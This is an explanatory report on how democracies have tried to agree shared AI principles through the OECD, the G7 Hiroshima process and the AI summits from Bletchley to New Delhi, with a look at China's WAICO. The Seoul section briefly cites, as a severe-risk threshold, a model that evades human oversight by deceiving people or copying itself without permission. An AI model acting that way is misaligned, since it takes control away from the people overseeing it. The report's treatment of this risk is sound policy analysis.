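# Shared AI principles among democracies: what the G7 and the AI Safety Summits have agreed, and what limits them

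## What a shared baseline is and how to tell whether one exists

A shared baseline for artificial intelligence (AI) is the minimum set of commitments that every party to an international agreement accepts, though each may add further rules at home. These commitments are called baseline principles, such as that an AI system should be safe or that someone should answer for what it does. Democratic governments have been trying to agree on such principles since 2019, mostly through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Group of Seven (G7) and a series of summits that began in Britain in November 2023. Some of the resulting texts cover all AI, while others concentrate on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

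### Why governments want common principles

Companies sell the same AI models in most rich countries, and no single government oversees everything that happens with them. On 9 November 2026, the Élysée, the French president's office, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*. The declaration starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone, because the models' development, use and effects cross borders.

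Conflicting rules also cost companies money. OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* divides the costs into finding out which rules apply, changing the product to fit them, and proving to each country's authorities that it fits. Financial firms put the cost of divergent rules at 5 to 10% of their annual turnover, or some $780 billion a year, and smaller firms suffer most. That figure may not be reliable or apply to AI developers, because it comes from bodies representing accountants and business, reflects what firms perceive, and concerns finance. But it suggests why companies that dislike regulation may still want governments to adopt similar rules.

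Countries also fear being undercut. If one country imposes costly safety duties and its neighbour does not, developers have a reason to move to the neighbour, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. The neighbour may also free-ride, benefiting from the safety that others pay for.

These arguments support different kinds of agreement. A developer worried about costs would accept any single rule, even a very weak one, but a government worried about arbitrage needs a minimum standard that even the laxest important country follows. The OECD lists drawbacks of common rules alongside the benefits: each country moves away from the rules that would suit it best, gives up some sovereignty (real or perceived), and finds it harder to change its rules later.

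### Four degrees of agreement

Governments can agree to different degrees. The terms below have no internationally agreed definitions, as the OECD acknowledges, and the categories overlap, but examples from products other than AI show the differences well enough.

The loosest form of shared baseline is a set of common principles, where governments accept the same aims and write their own laws to meet them. Food safety works roughly this way. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the United Nations' food and health agencies, publishes international standards that governments draw on when they write food laws, though those laws still differ from country to country.

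Rules are interoperable when work done to satisfy one country's requirements counts towards another's. For example, under an OECD system called Mutual Acceptance of Data, a chemical safety test run in one participating country counts in the others, so the manufacturer need not repeat it. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. The OECD estimates that this system and the related harmonisation of chemical safety tools save more than €309 million a year. The AI equivalent would be a single safety evaluation that a developer could give to regulators in several countries, each free to draw its own conclusion.

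With mutual recognition, a country accepts another's rules, or another's inspections, in place of its own. The European Union and the United States have separate standards for organic food, but each treats the other's as equivalent, so a producer who meets one can sell in both markets. Recognizing another country's rules is rare except within the European Union and between Australia and New Zealand. Most mutual recognition agreements cover only testing and certification, allowing a laboratory in one country to certify that a product meets the other's rules.

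*The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) examines the European market, the Australia–New Zealand arrangement and a 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Union. According to the OECD's summary, mutual recognition agreements work only where the rules already differ little and the governments trust each other's regulators. Mutual recognition therefore tends to follow from a shared baseline and is a poor way to create one.

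Harmonisation, or identical law, is the closest degree of alignment. Australia and New Zealand have a joint programme of energy-efficiency rules for appliances and other equipment, so a manufacturer faces one set of requirements. Even so, two authorities can enforce the same words differently. OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation* found that governments have shifted from complete harmonisation towards more flexible options.

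The democracies say they want a fairly loose form of coordination on AI rules, usually called regulatory coherence. Under it, countries' laws differ but rest on common principles, and a company can comply with all of them at once. Coherence is less demanding than interoperability. If two countries each required a safety report, in different formats and on different dates, a developer could comply with both by writing two reports, and the rules would be coherent. They would be interoperable only if one report satisfied both countries.

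The G7 leaders' communiqué from Hiroshima in May 2023, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy reproduces in *G7 and Artificial Intelligence*, stressed interoperability between AI governance frameworks while accepting that "approaches and policy instruments" may vary among members. Hiroki Habuka, in *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, read this as a decision not to attempt harmonisation. That seems right. Nobody promised to remove the differences between American and European laws, so those differences are not in themselves a failure.

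### Soft law and its attractions

Nearly all the agreements on AI are soft law, meaning declarations, principles and codes that governments or companies endorse but no court enforces. The OECD's AI principles, for example, are a Recommendation of its Council. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD describes it as a political commitment that carries an expectation that governments will do their best to follow it. Under OECD rules, hard law would require a Council Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain.

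A government that means what it says may still have reasons to choose the weaker form. APEC, the forum for economic co-operation among Pacific Rim economies, gives several in its guidance on informal co-operation. Informal co-operation costs less to set up and maintain, and it lets regulators build the trust that deeper co-operation needs. Participants can leave easily, and each can change its own policy without asking the rest. This last reason matters for AI because the technology changes quickly, and a treaty drafted around one year's systems may fit the next year's badly.

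The ease of leaving such agreements is also their weakness. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, notes that looser forms of co-operation demand less of governments but may do less to reduce friction, and that there is little research on which forms work best and when. Critics of soft law on AI tend to be blunter. The day after the newest of these texts was published, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth.

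### The G7, the OECD and the summits

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no treaty and no power to bind its members. The presidency rotates each year, and the country holding it hosts the leaders' summit and invites guests. CAIDP traces the G7's interest in AI to 2016, when Japan's communications minister proposed eight principles to G7 colleagues, very similar to those the OECD later adopted. In May 2023 the leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process, which has produced guiding principles, a code of conduct for AI developers and a voluntary reporting framework. The members have since become less able to agree on joint statements. According to Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026), the leaders' meetings in both 2025 and 2026 ended without a joint final communiqué.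 At Evian in France in June 2026, they instead published nine separate documents on particular themes.

The OECD is a larger and more permanent body, founded in 1961. It has 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies, and a staff who collect data, compare policies and draft standards. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually known as the OECD AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society developed its substance in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. Non-members can also adhere to it, and by May 2024 the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union. The G7 relies heavily on the OECD because it has no staff of its own to do the technical work.

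The AI summits are the newest of the three and the most open. The first, the AI Safety Summit, took place at Bletchley Park in Milton Keynes on 1 and 2 November 2023, though it is sometimes called the "London" summit. Britain invited China as well as its allies. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, with Geneva due in 2027. Each host has chosen its own theme, and the official titles have changed accordingly, with Paris holding the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Some work has still carried over between summits. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a strand of the Paris meeting that continued two projects from the earlier summits, a network of government AI testing institutes and an international scientific report on the risks.

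The main agreements, in order of date, are these.

| Date | Agreement | Made by | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | OECD members and other adherents | Recommendation |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles, drawn from the OECD's | G20 leaders, Osaka | Principles |
| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO member states | Recommendation |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct | G7 | Principles and voluntary code |
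| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the first AI summit | Declaration |
| 3 May 2024 | Revised OECD AI Principles | OECD members and other adherents | Recommendation |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Governments at the second AI summit | Declaration |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, at Seoul | Voluntary promises |
| September 2024 | Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature | Council of Europe | Treaty |
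| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Governments at the third AI summit | Declaration |
| June 2025 | Statement on AI for Prosperity | G7 leaders, Kananaskis | Declaration |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Governments at the fourth AI summit | Declaration |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | States, companies and civil society groups | Declaration |

Only the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

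### Four tests of a baseline

A long list of agreements is weak evidence of a shared baseline, because governments can sign many texts without changing what they do. Four tests provide better evidence.

One test of a shared baseline is whether the texts agree in meaning as well as wording. In 2023 the G7 members agreed that AI rules should be "risk-based", but Habuka pointed out that the phrase meant different things in Europe and the United States. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four classes of risk according to their purpose and who uses them. Social scoring by governments, for example, is in the forbidden class. The American standards agency's framework asks users to assess each system by how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. A company could follow the American framework carefully and still not know which European class its product belonged to.

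One test of a shared baseline is whether the same countries sign. If an important country doesn't, the baseline can't protect the others from being undercut. Soft law makes it easy to decline, as the United States and the United Kingdom did with the Paris summit statement. Which countries sign matters more than how many. For frontier models, a statement with sixty signatures may be worth less than one with seven if only the smaller group includes the country where the leading developers are based.

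One test of a shared baseline is whether a developer that offers the same model in Tokyo, Brussels and Toronto faces increasingly similar requirements on what records to keep, which tests to run and whom to tell when something goes wrong. If these requirements are converging, the principles may be having an effect. Habuka found that at the time of the Hiroshima summit, the European Union and Canada were promoting comprehensive binding law, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred sector-by-sector guidance. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, expresses doubt that the OECD's urging will be enough to stem such divergence.

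This test is hard to apply because duties can converge for reasons unrelated to any declaration. A company may find it simplest to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, and smaller countries often copy a bigger neighbour. Convergence is therefore evidence that an agreement had an effect only where someone can trace the new duty back to it, for instance through a law that borrows the agreement's definitions.

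The OECD Recommendation requires one of the organisation's committees to report on how governments are implementing the principles. Its 2024 report concluded that the adherents were implementing them and that the text remained fully relevant. The committee represents many of the same governments that made the promise, so this is closer to self-assessment than to audit. Reporting is also slow. That report came five years after the principles were adopted, and ChatGPT was released during that time. The next is due within five years of the 2024 revision, and after that the committee need report only once a decade.

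## Choosing the forum, a small group of democracies or an open summit

Before governments can write a common text on AI, they have to decide whom to invite. A small group of like-minded countries can usually agree on more, because its members already trust each other's officials to some degree, but it represents a minority of the world and leaves out China. An open summit can include China and the global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), but each additional government may object to part of the text. Since 2023 the democracies have tried both formats, on one occasion holding them on consecutive days in the same building.

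### The arguments

A small group can name values that a larger one may leave out. The Seoul summit of May 2024 allows a fairly clean comparison because two groups of governments agreed texts a day apart. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains both. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union called for co-operation to protect and promote "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and the EU, now including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, agreed a longer statement that mentioned human rights but not democratic values or the rule of law.

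Small groups are also suited to sharing secrets. If a test shows how a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the result is useful to anyone trying to build one, so a government will want to share it only with governments it trusts.

Some politicians go further and object to any partnership with authoritarian states. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that relying on cheap technology from such states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to the German broadcaster DW. Vance was talking about technology partnerships, not signing declarations, but a government that holds this view has little reason to write AI principles with Beijing.

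The case for open meetings rests partly on legitimacy, because AI will affect people everywhere and most of them live in countries that no small group would include. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern the technology and that every nation needs a say. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, has urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers do not end up in charge.

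There is also a practical case for including China, apart from fairness. Its core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, and it had more than 6,200 AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). If the worry is that someone somewhere will release a dangerous model, an agreement that excludes all of those companies leaves a large gap.

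Supporters of small groups can reply that including a country in the talks achieves little if the agreed text contains no demands. They can add that China's signature on a non-binding declaration doesn't show what Chinese developers will do. That is true, but it applies equally to an American or French signature.

Clarifying the purpose of the agreement would resolve much of this disagreement. Testing frontier models before release mainly concerns the few governments whose companies build them, and the only difficult question is whether to include China. Sharing the benefits of AI, or helping poorer countries use it, concerns nearly everyone, so a small group of rich democracies can't settle those matters alone. The summits have tried to address both, and their emphasis has changed with each host.

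### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain invited China to the first summit, and China attended and signed the declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. The list includes all of the G7, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia. New Zealand added its name almost a year later, on 23 October 2024.

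The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed, without setting deadlines, to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own risk-based policies, which could differ from country to country.

On the second day, a smaller group met without China. It consisted of the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, together with ten AI developers and cloud companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that external evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be used, if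 they could do so securely, and to develop shared testing standards "in due course".

This was only a statement by the British chair, and phrases like "as appropriate" gave the governments discretion. But it was more specific than anything the 28 countries had signed. It specified an activity (testing), a time (before and after deployment) and who was responsible for ensuring it happened. It also referred to working with governments "with aligned interests", which is a plain argument for a small group by diplomatic standards.

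### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together, and this time they formally split the signatories into groups. The Seoul Declaration of 21 May came from the same ten countries and European Union that had met on the second day at Bletchley. The ten are the G7 plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. They share advanced technology and good relations with Washington, but they aren't strictly all democracies, because one party has governed Singapore since before independence.

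The leaders backed the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and noted the safety promises 16 companies had made at the summit. In an annex, they said they aimed to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, in an international network.

The next day's ministerial statement had more supporters, with 27 countries and the EU. Mexico and New Zealand were new since Bletchley, while Brazil, China and Ireland were no longer on the list (though the EU's support covers Ireland in a sense). China attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreements, according to MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, which gave no reason.

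The ministers said they would work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without proper safeguards. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

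The ministers wrote that they planned to collaborate "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", which is much weaker than the commitment to agree thresholds collectively that Computer Weekly reported in *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. Even so, no other text from the four summits comes as close to a promise that outsiders could check.

### Paris, February 2025

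The third summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, was much larger, with over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired it. Investment and public benefits took up much of the time that Bletchley had given to catastrophic risk.

About sixty countries signed the closing statement, though published counts differ a little. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green counted 57 states in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, while the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, counted 60 national governments. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories, including bodies such as the African Union Commission. China, India, the European Union and five of the G7 countries signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

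The statement's priorities included making AI open, ethical and safe, avoiding market concentration, helping workers, and making AI environmentally sustainable. None of them covered the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready by then. A note at the top of the text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limited the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with previous summits.

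Britain gave similar reasons each time it was asked about its refusal to sign the Paris declaration. On the day, Downing Street said the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Five months later, in a letter answering a question from the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

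Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was not convinced. He said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. His point is a good one, since Britain had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which it had steered itself and which also gives no practical detail on global governance. That declaration does discuss misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, though, so Britain's complaint about security may have been better founded than its complaint about clarity.

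The United States gave no formal reason, as the Law Gazette noted. The best indication is the speech in which Vance warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". If that was the reason, the two governments refused on opposite grounds, because the British said they wanted a text with more in it and the Americans wanted less regulation. No redraft could easily have satisfied both, since the extra detail on governance that Britain asked for would presumably have made the United States less willing to sign.

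Critics of the Paris text were similarly split. Tasioulas and colleagues at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed the shift away from the earlier summits' concentration on AI safety but thought governments had missed a chance to advance global governance. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity", but because he thought it had done too little about the dangers.

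### New Delhi, February 2026

Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the summit, held from 16 to 21 February 2026, was the first of the series in the global South. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*.

Press counts of the signatories differ because governments kept joining after the summit closed. The count was 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The fullest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 signatories: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

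All seven G7 countries are on that list, including the United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed in Paris. China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine are on it too. Surprisingly, Nigeria is missing, though it supported the widest text at each of the previous three summits. South Africa and Thailand, which signed in Paris, are also missing.

The text demands little of its signatories, and one that the United States, Russia, China and Iran can all endorse is unlikely to demand more. It has seven themes, from skills and scientific research to energy efficiency, and under each the signatories acknowledge some initiative, such as a charter on wider access to AI or a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The usual verb is "take note", which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that something exists without making any commitment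 about it. In the section on security, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. The terms "risk", "frontier" and "human rights" do not appear in the text.

India set out to hold a different kind of meeting, mainly about who gets to use AI, and its initiatives on access and training may be useful to countries with few computers and few engineers. But the declaration adds nothing to Bletchley as a baseline for safety, and it is hard to name anything a signatory would have to change to comply with it.

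### Whether more signatures meant weaker promises

The table shows how the G7 countries, the European Union and China responded to each summit's main text.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 (leaders and ministers) | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes, both | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes, both | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes, both | Yes | Yes |
| Italy | Yes | Yes, both | Yes | Yes |
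| Japan | Yes | Yes, both | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, both | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes, both | No | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, both | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Countries in all | 28, later 29 | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | About 60 | 90 |

Texts with more signatories generally contained weaker commitments. The most specific commitments, on testing and on thresholds, came from groups of ten and 27 countries, while the text with the least substance has 90 signatories. This is what one would expect if every signatory has to accept every line.

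One exception to this pattern was Seoul, where the wider group made the more specific promise. The leaders of the ten countries agreed a fairly general declaration, while the 27 ministers discussed thresholds and gave examples of severe risk. Perhaps technology ministers are more willing than heads of government to write down technical detail.

Timing also makes the comparison harder. The Paris and New Delhi summits were much bigger than the first two, but they also had different subjects, and a new American administration took office three weeks before Paris. A meeting of ten countries in February 2025 might also have produced a text with little substance. The G7 is evidence for this, since its leaders ended both their 2025 and 2026 summits without a joint communiqué.

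The record also does not show that China weakened the texts. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned the potential for catastrophic harm, and the two countries that refused to sign in Paris were the United States and the United Kingdom, close allies that have usually agreed with each other. The best evidence against China is that it did not join the Seoul ministerial statement, but this is hard to give much weight without knowing why. On balance, the attitude of the US government, whose country is home to the leading AI companies, seems to have mattered more than the number of participants. A small group that includes the United States depends on that attitude at least as much as a large one does.

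### Letting a small group write and others join

Japan has tried a middle course, in which a small group writes the text and then seeks wider support. The G7 agreed the Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct in October 2023. In May 2024 the Japanese prime minister, Kishida Fumio, announced a Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for other governments willing to support them. It started with about 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*.

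The Friends Group had grown to 57 countries and one region by October 2025, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It had 66 members by March 2026, when it held its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). A parallel Partners' Community for companies and international organisations grew from 26 to 38 members over the same five months.

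The advantage of this method is that new members join the Friends Group after the text is written, so a government can stay out but can't weaken it. At an open summit, ninety governments negotiate, and they cut the draft until all of them can accept it. Both the United States and the United Kingdom belong to the Friends Group, but neither signed the Paris statement.

Most of these countries had no say in what they are supporting. Guterres's complaint about a handful of countries applies to the Hiroshima texts too, even though 66 governments have since supported them. Joining also commits governments to very little, since they support the "spirit" of the process and the action plan they agreed for 2026 is voluntary.

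Joining the Friends Group requires so little that membership no longer indicates much about a government's values. *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists as members the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, and Laos and Viet Nam, both one-party states. The group's growth from 49 to 66 members is therefore good evidence that governments like to associate themselves with the G7's principles, but not that they have adopted them.

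Democracies can also attend the largest meeting available and act as a bloc inside it. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries. A Swiss minister, Albert Rösti, spoke there for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty governments that work together on human rights online. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Rösti wanted AI firmly anchored in human rights and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. He also asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026), meaning one in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments.

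Speaking at an open summit avoids the charge of exclusion and lets forty governments say publicly what 170 would never sign, but their speeches don't commit the other governments there.

### China's rival organisation

China has taken part in the open summits while building a body of its own. In 2023 President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which stressed national sovereignty and treated AI as a public good to be developed under the United Nations. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li told an audience with many delegates from developing countries that an AI "monopoly" was emerging, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

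Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The founders included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Brazil and South Africa. Eight more countries acceded soon afterwards. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), and the eighth was Dominica.

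The most useful description of WAICO is SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC is a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies. A council of members makes WAICO's decisions, a secretariat carries them out, and any state may apply to join. Its priorities are to train people and share technology, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the UN's work. No G7 country is a member, nor are India, Singapore or South Korea.

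WAICO is more formal than anything the democracies have built around the summits, which have no treaty, no permanent staff and a new host each year. Its substance is harder to judge, because its stated aims include reducing risks, but its three priorities are about spreading AI and don't include testing dangerous models. So far it looks more like an alternative to the New Delhi agenda than to the Bletchley one.

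It can offer practical help. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that, at the opening of the Shanghai conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Divided among the other 36 members, that would be fewer than 30 places a year each, and the offer isn't limited to members. But a ministry with a handful of AI specialists may value the training more than another declaration of principles.

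Opinions differ on what WAICO is for. China Economic Review described it as a push to shape global governance from outside the UN system. Guterres attended the signing and, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. SESEC saw WAICO as an attempt to create an alternative to existing rules and compared it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. SESEC left open whether members would have real influence or would adopt standards led by China.

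The membership lists suggest that many governments do not see themselves as choosing a side. Of WAICO's 37 members, 19 endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside the United States. At least four (Laos, Malaysia, Serbia and Viet Nam) also belong to Japan's Friends Group.

China organised WAICO, a rival to the summits, even though it had a place at them. It had signed at both Bletchley and Paris by the time Li proposed WAICO, and it signed again in New Delhi five months before the Shanghai ceremony. This weakens the argument that summits should be open because countries left outside will set up something of their own, though a wholly closed process would hardly have made a rival less likely.

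### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the event. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

When Parmelin announced the Geneva meeting in February 2026, the plan was to focus on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, published that August, sets two broader priorities, prosperity for all and trustworthy use, and does not mention law. The office says it has kept the framework open so that it can adapt to a fast-moving field. It will consult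 governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups in the months before the summit.

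## Writing a text that every government can accept

Most of what the democracies have agreed about AI is in three sets of documents: the OECD AI Principles of 2019, the principles and code of conduct that the G7 published on 30 October 2023, and the Bletchley Declaration of two days later. They overlap a good deal on values and differ most on the specific steps developers should take.

### The OECD principles

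Half of the OECD Recommendation is advice to governments on research funding, digital infrastructure, policy, skills and international co-operation. The other half is the five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in building, deploying or operating an AI system.

The principle on inclusive growth and well-being is the broadest, and amounts to a hope that AI will benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality. Under the principle on human rights and democratic values, AI actors should respect the rule of law, fairness, privacy and labour rights, and keep humans able to oversee their systems. Transparency means telling people when they are dealing with AI and giving those harmed by it enough information to challenge the result. Robustness, security and safety mean that a system should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, even under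 foreseeable misuse. Accountability means that AI actors answer for their systems, keep records of the data and decisions behind them, and manage risks at each phase of a system's life.

The OECD has changed the text twice. In November 2023 it widened the definition of an AI system to include those that produce "content", which brought in chatbots and image generators. In May 2024 it revised the principles to cover misinformation, deliberate misuse and intellectual property, and added a clause on mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system that behaves badly. The OECD (2024) explained in a report to its Council that this clause responded to the discussions at Bletchley Park about humans losing control of AI, so the summit had some effect on an older and more formal text.

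Some changes qualified the principles rather than making them stricter. Under the OECD's 2019 version, people harmed by a decision could challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Under the current version, from 2024, everyone affected should get plain information, including the sources of the data, but only "where feasible and useful". The 2019 version also listed bias among the risks to manage, which the 2024 version narrowed to "harmful" bias.

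### The Hiroshima principles and code

The OECD wrote for all AI. The G7 wrote for organisations developing the most advanced systems, and produced two documents with the same eleven headings. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* gives each heading a short explanation, and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* adds detail and examples. In brief, developers should:

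1. identify, test for and reduce risks, before and after release;
2. watch for weaknesses and misuse after release;
3. publish what their systems can and can't do;
4. share information about incidents with other developers, governments and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. secure their systems, including the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy);
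7. help users to identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks;
8. give priority to research on safety;
9. give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease;
10. help to develop international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

Some accounts list twelve principles because a later G7 text, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, extends the eleven to everyone involved with AI and adds one on using advanced AI responsibly.

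### The Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration, which China also signed, came closer to a shared account of the risks. It defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models, along with some narrower systems that could do similar harm. It attributes the danger to deliberate misuse and to failures to keep models in line with what humans intend, and adds that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

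Most of the familiar values, including human rights, fairness and privacy, appear in the UK government's published text, but only in a single sentence that lists them as matters that need attention. The governments' actual commitments were about research and policy. For example, they resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier safety.

In the table below, "named" means that a subject appears but nobody undertakes, or urges anyone else, to do anything specific about it.

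| Commitment | OECD principles | Hiroshima texts | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Named |
| Fairness and less bias | Yes | Yes | Named |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Named |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety throughout a system's life | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Democratic values and the rule of law | Yes | Yes | No |
| International technical standards | Yes | Yes | No |
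| Intellectual property | Since 2024 | Yes | No |
| Safety testing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Letting people challenge an AI system's output | Yes | No | No |
| Labour rights | Yes | No | No |
| Means to override or retire a harmful system | Since 2024 | No | No |
| Testing by independent outsiders | No | Yes | No |
| Sharing information about incidents | No | Yes | No |
| Protecting model weights | No | Yes | No |
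| Marking AI-generated content | No | Yes | No |
| International research network on frontier safety | No | No | Yes |

Only general commitments appear in all three. Almost all the commitments specific enough for an engineer to act on are in the Hiroshima texts alone, and the OECD's text is the strongest on the rights of people affected by AI decisions. The row on democratic values follows the same pattern as the two Seoul texts.

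### One commitment traced: testing before release

A developer might reasonably test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before releasing it. A commitment to do this is one of the easiest safety commitments to state, but its wording has changed with each text.

| Text | Who should act | When | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 and 2024 | All AI actors, by managing risk | At each phase of a system's life | "Should", depending on role, context and ability to act |
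| Hiroshima code, 30 October 2023 | Developers of the most advanced systems, with outside testers | At several points, "in particular before deployment" | Voluntary; attention to listed dangers "as appropriate" |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Developers of frontier AI | No time given for testing | A "particularly strong responsibility" |
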